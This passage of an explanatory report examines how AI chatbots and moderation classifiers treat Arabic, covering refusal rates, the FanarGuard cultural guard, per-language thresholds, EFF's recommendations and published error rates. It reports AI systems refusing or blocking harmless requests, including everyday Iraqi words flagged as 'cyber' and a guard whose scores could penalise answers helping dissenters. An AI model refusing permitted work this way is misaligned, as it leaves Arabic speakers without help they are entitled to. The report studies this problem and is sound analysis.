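Before adopting any of these fixes, a developer should check whether its model refuses harmless requests more often in Arabic than in English. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested eight existing open models, using Arabic and English prompts built from the same templates. Six refused harmless requests less often in Arabic. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, refusing 6.4% in Arabic and 0.7% in English, which makes it a good candidate for retraining on Arabic. GPT-OSS-20B refused about 37% in Arabic and 36% in English, so making it less strict in every language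 would help Arabic speakers far more than closing the gap between the two.

### A guard built for Arabic

Adding a separate guard does not affect the main model's mathematical ability. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes one built at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The guard reads a question together with a chatbot's answer and scores the answer from 1 to 5, separately, on harmlessness and on how well it fits Arab cultural norms. Whoever uses the guard sets the score below which it blocks an answer.

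The safety examples came from public English datasets, translated with Google Translate. The cultural examples started from subjects on which users of the Fanar chatbot had complained about its answers. AI models wrote questions on these subjects and answered them with instructions to reflect either Arab and Middle Eastern values or Western liberal ones. A panel of AI judges scored the results. The harmlessness score was the judges' average, but the cultural score was the lowest any judge gave, so a single strict judge could lower it.

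On translated safety tests, the guard did almost as well in Arabic as in English. The comparison uses F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of flagged items that were harmful with the share of harmful items that a guard flagged. Its two-billion-parameter version scored 0.84 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. WildGuard, a larger guard designed for English, scored 0.86 in English and 0.57 in Arabic. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, scored 0.83 in Arabic, so a guard doesn't have to specialise in Arabic to do well on these tests.

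These results don't show how many harmless answers FanarGuard would block, because F1 also depends on how much harmful content a guard misses. The tests, like most of the training data, are in translated Arabic, which probably inflates its scores. FanarGuard also checks only answers, so it can't unblock a harmless question in Iraqi Arabic that another filter has already stopped.

The cultural score raises a different problem. The researchers give the example of a question about whether it is acceptable to eat frog meat. An answer that calls it a safe delicacy would pass an ordinary safety filter but conflict with dietary norms in many Arab societies. Few people would lose much from a more tactful answer to that question, but the subjects also include secularism, male guardianship laws, leaving Islam, and homosexuality. The judges' instructions assign the lowest score to an answer that, among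 other things, promotes views in conflict with "core cultural or religious values", and a 3 to a balanced answer "without clear deference to regional norms".

If a Saudi woman asks a chatbot for help with an essay against male guardianship, its answer could therefore score low because it helped her. The same could happen when a gay teenager in Cairo asks whether anything is wrong with him. Setting the cultural threshold to its most permissive level would not fully solve this, because the judges are also instructed to consider Arab culture and Islamic values when scoring harmlessness.

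Fatehkia and colleagues have a reasonable case for measuring cultural fit. Their users had complained, and a chatbot that insults someone's religion serves them badly. The guard also matched human opinion fairly well. On 1,448 answers, the best version differed from the annotators' average score by 0.79 points, about as much as one annotator differed from the other two. But there were only three annotators, and the researchers deliberately ignored differences within Arab societies. A guard that predicted majority opinion perfectly could still silence dissenters and minorities.

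The annotators gave a quarter of the answers a cultural score below 3. If a company blocked everything below that score, even a guard that agreed with the annotators exactly would block one in four answers to questions like these. The figures do not show which low-scoring answers were insults and which were reasoned disagreement, and a company would need to know that before using the score to block anything. The rule itself would be wrong, like Meta's old ban on "shaheed", and a more accurate guard would only enforce it more thoroughly. It would be safer to use a low cultural score to prompt a more careful answer.

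### Different thresholds for different languages

A company that can't improve a poor Arabic classifier can still change the score at which it acts on a post. In this invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful posts again form overlapping bell curves. Their centres are three standard deviations apart in English and two in Arabic. Both languages share one threshold, which is midway between the centres in each.

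| Setting | English: harmless removed / harmful missed | Arabic: harmless removed / harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 7% / 7% | 16% / 16% |
| Higher threshold for Arabic | 7% / 7% | 7% / 31% |
| Lower threshold for English | 16% / 2% | 16% / 16% |

Either change makes the false-positive rates equal, but lowering the English threshold helps nobody who writes in Arabic.

If 1% of 10,000 Arabic posts break the rules, raising the threshold for removing Arabic posts prevents about 910 wrongful removals but misses 15 more violations, or one for every 61 posts spared. If 10% break the rules, as might happen during a war, it misses one more violation for every five or six posts spared. Many of the people harmed by the missed violations would also be Arabic speakers, such as women facing blackmail or abuse in Arabic. Others would be the targets of incitement, including Israelis.

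Setting different thresholds for Arabic and English can still hold everyone to one standard, despite the usual objection, because the same score can mean different things in different languages. Suppose posts scoring 0.8 break the rules 80% of the time in English but only 50% of the time in Arabic. A shared threshold of 0.8 would then remove Arabic posts on weaker evidence. Raising the Arabic threshold until posts at the cutoff were also 80% likely to break the rules would apply the same standard of evidence to both languages.

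The objection is much stronger when scores already mean the same thing in both languages. In the table, if violations are equally common in Arabic and English, a post at the shared threshold is equally likely to break the rules in either. Raising the threshold only for Arabic would leave up some Arabic posts that were more likely to be violations than some English posts the system removed. The number of harmless posts spared doesn't justify special treatment for Arabic either. At a base rate of 1%, raising the English threshold by the same amount would spare about 47 harmless posts for each extra violation missed, nearly as many as for Arabic.

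A company should correct classifier scores that mean different things across languages, then apply the same standard of evidence to every language. If a gap in wrongful blocks remains, the company needs a better classifier or more human review.

Even correcting the scores requires labelled posts in each dialect and software that can recognise the dialect. People could also switch to the dialect with the most lenient threshold. A company can also use separate thresholds to remove more, as Meta did when it lowered the certainty it required for comments from the Palestinian territories to 25%.

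The Oversight Board asked Meta to explain how it chose the thresholds for leaving posts alone, sending them to reviewers or removing them. Meta replied that its website already covered the subject. Its answer described how classifiers learn from reviewers and which posts get reviewed first, but not how the company picks a threshold.

### Making each mistake less harmful

In July 2026 EFF published eight recommendations on automated moderation. It wants automation to assist human moderators instead of replacing them, and it wants people to decide appeals promptly, after hearing the user's explanation. It also asks companies to disclose when they use automation, assess its effects on human rights, and audit their own systems and their contractors'. The audits should pay particular attention to neglected languages and conflict zones.

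EFF introduces the recommendations with the leaked 77% figure, which it presents as the rate at which algorithms deleted nonviolent Arabic content. That reading is almost certainly wrong, but none of the recommendations depends on it. The greater weakness is that EFF doesn't estimate the recommendations' cost or effect.

Human review of every automated decision would be extremely expensive. TikTok's systems removed 186.6 million videos in the third quarter of 2025. At 170 videos a day, the pace one of its moderators described to Elswah, checking them all would take about 17,000 people working full time. Checking only the most severe penalties would take far fewer people. If a platform planned to suspend 100,000 accounts in a quarter and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 32 reviewers. Reviewing penalties before they take effect would let a real scammer or recruiter keep posting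 in the meantime, so a platform might suspend the most dangerous accounts at once and review them within hours.

A second check reduces wrongful blocks only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless accounts and a reviewer catches four in five of those errors, 0.8% of harmless accounts lose access. If the reviewer misreads the same dialect in the same way, the figure stays close to 4%. Human reviewers can also fail, as when two people wrongly removed the Al Jazeera post in 2021. Meta's routing of posts by dialect should make human review more useful. EFF prefers human reviewers, but relying on them could increase errors if an AI model were better at interpreting the dialect than the available staff. A person might still notice something that several similar models had missed.

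Giving reasons in the user's own language costs a company little and helps people decide whether to appeal. The reason has to be specific enough for the user to dispute. Researchers who asked Anthropic's system about everyday Iraqi words received a message calling their questions a "cyber" problem, which wouldn't explain the problem to most people even in perfect Arabic. Naming the word or passage that triggered a block would be more useful, but it would also help abusers get around the filter. A company might therefore give full details for minor violations and fewer for, say, requests about weapons.

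A successful appeal should also prevent similar mistakes. Restoring a post helps the person who posted it, but correcting a media bank helps everyone who shared the same video, and adding the case to a classifier's training data may help people who write something similar. Meta says that it reassesses many classifiers after each human review and deliberately sends reviewers content that its models handle poorly. This could work well for dialects if the reviewers understand them, but if they don't, their errors will be concentrated in the content where the classifier most needs correct labels.

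Training the system only on appeals would also overrepresent people who are willing to appeal. A company should add a random sample of uncontested removals, and check separately for mistakes in the rules themselves, which appeals cannot correct.

Old flags should expire, because a few flags spread over a long period are weak evidence of abuse. In the earlier example, a provider that suspended anyone with three flags in 100 harmless requests would suspend 8% of users with a 1% false-positive rate and 77% of those with a 4% rate. If it cleared the flags after every 20 requests, and the errors were independent, it would suspend about 0.5% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is still a large gap. Expiry would also let an abuser avoid suspension indefinitely by drawing no more than two flags in each set of 20 requests. A provider could reduce that risk by keeping flags that a reviewer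 had confirmed.

EFF also urges lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate how platforms design their systems. On that view, it would be a mistake to set a threshold for Arabic by law, but requiring companies to publish their error rates would still leave the design to them.

### Publishing error rates by language

In its opinion on "shaheed", the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish regular assessments of the classifiers that enforce its dangerous organisations policy, in a form that allowed comparisons between languages or regions. Meta said it did not intend to collect and share this data because of "a number of limitations", which it did not name. It said it would keep assessing accuracy internally, and had begun to do so separately for different types of violation within the policy. Meta nevertheless classed the recommendation as partly implemented and considered the matter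 closed.

There are good reasons to be cautious about publishing error rates by dialect. A table showing that Meta misses the most violations in one dialect would help people who want to break the rules in it. Meta could deal with this by delaying publication or giving ranges. Readers could also draw the wrong conclusion from false discovery rates, which rise when violations are rare. Meta could deal with that by publishing false-positive rates and missed violations together.

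Cost is a weaker excuse for not measuring false positives in each language. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless posts per language. If five people labelled every post, at 170 posts a day each, labelling would take about 690 person-days per language, or three months for 11 people. Finding native speakers of every dialect would be harder than paying them.

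Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break those indicators down by each official language of the member states. Arabic is not one of those languages, so a platform can comply without publishing an error rate for it, even though millions of people in the EU speak it. Extending the requirement to any language with enough users in the EU would close this gap for those speakers, and would probably produce useful evidence about the moderation of Standard Arabic outside the EU. It would reveal less about dialects that few people in Europe write.

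AI developers publish some over-refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model refused 0.06% of harmless test requests, compared with 0.71% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The summary lists Arabic among seven languages in the tests of harmful requests. If the harmless requests were spread evenly over the same languages, Mythos Preview refused at most 0.42% of those in Arabic and Opus 4.6 at most about 5%, the rates if every refusal was in Arabic. An average as low as Mythos Preview's is therefore reassuring about every language in the test, but one like Opus 4.6's could hide a rate of several percent in a single language.

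The version the developer tested also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and most people can use only Fable. The Iraqi refusals probably came from Fable 5's additional safeguards, so a test of Mythos could miss such errors entirely.

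Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. But it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and it expects the classifiers to still block some harmless uses. That may be a sensible tradeoff for cybersecurity, but the card's executive summary gives no false-positive rate in any language. Anthropic could measure the effect on Arabic speakers by sending Fable harmless requests in several dialects with its safeguards on, then publish the share blocked.
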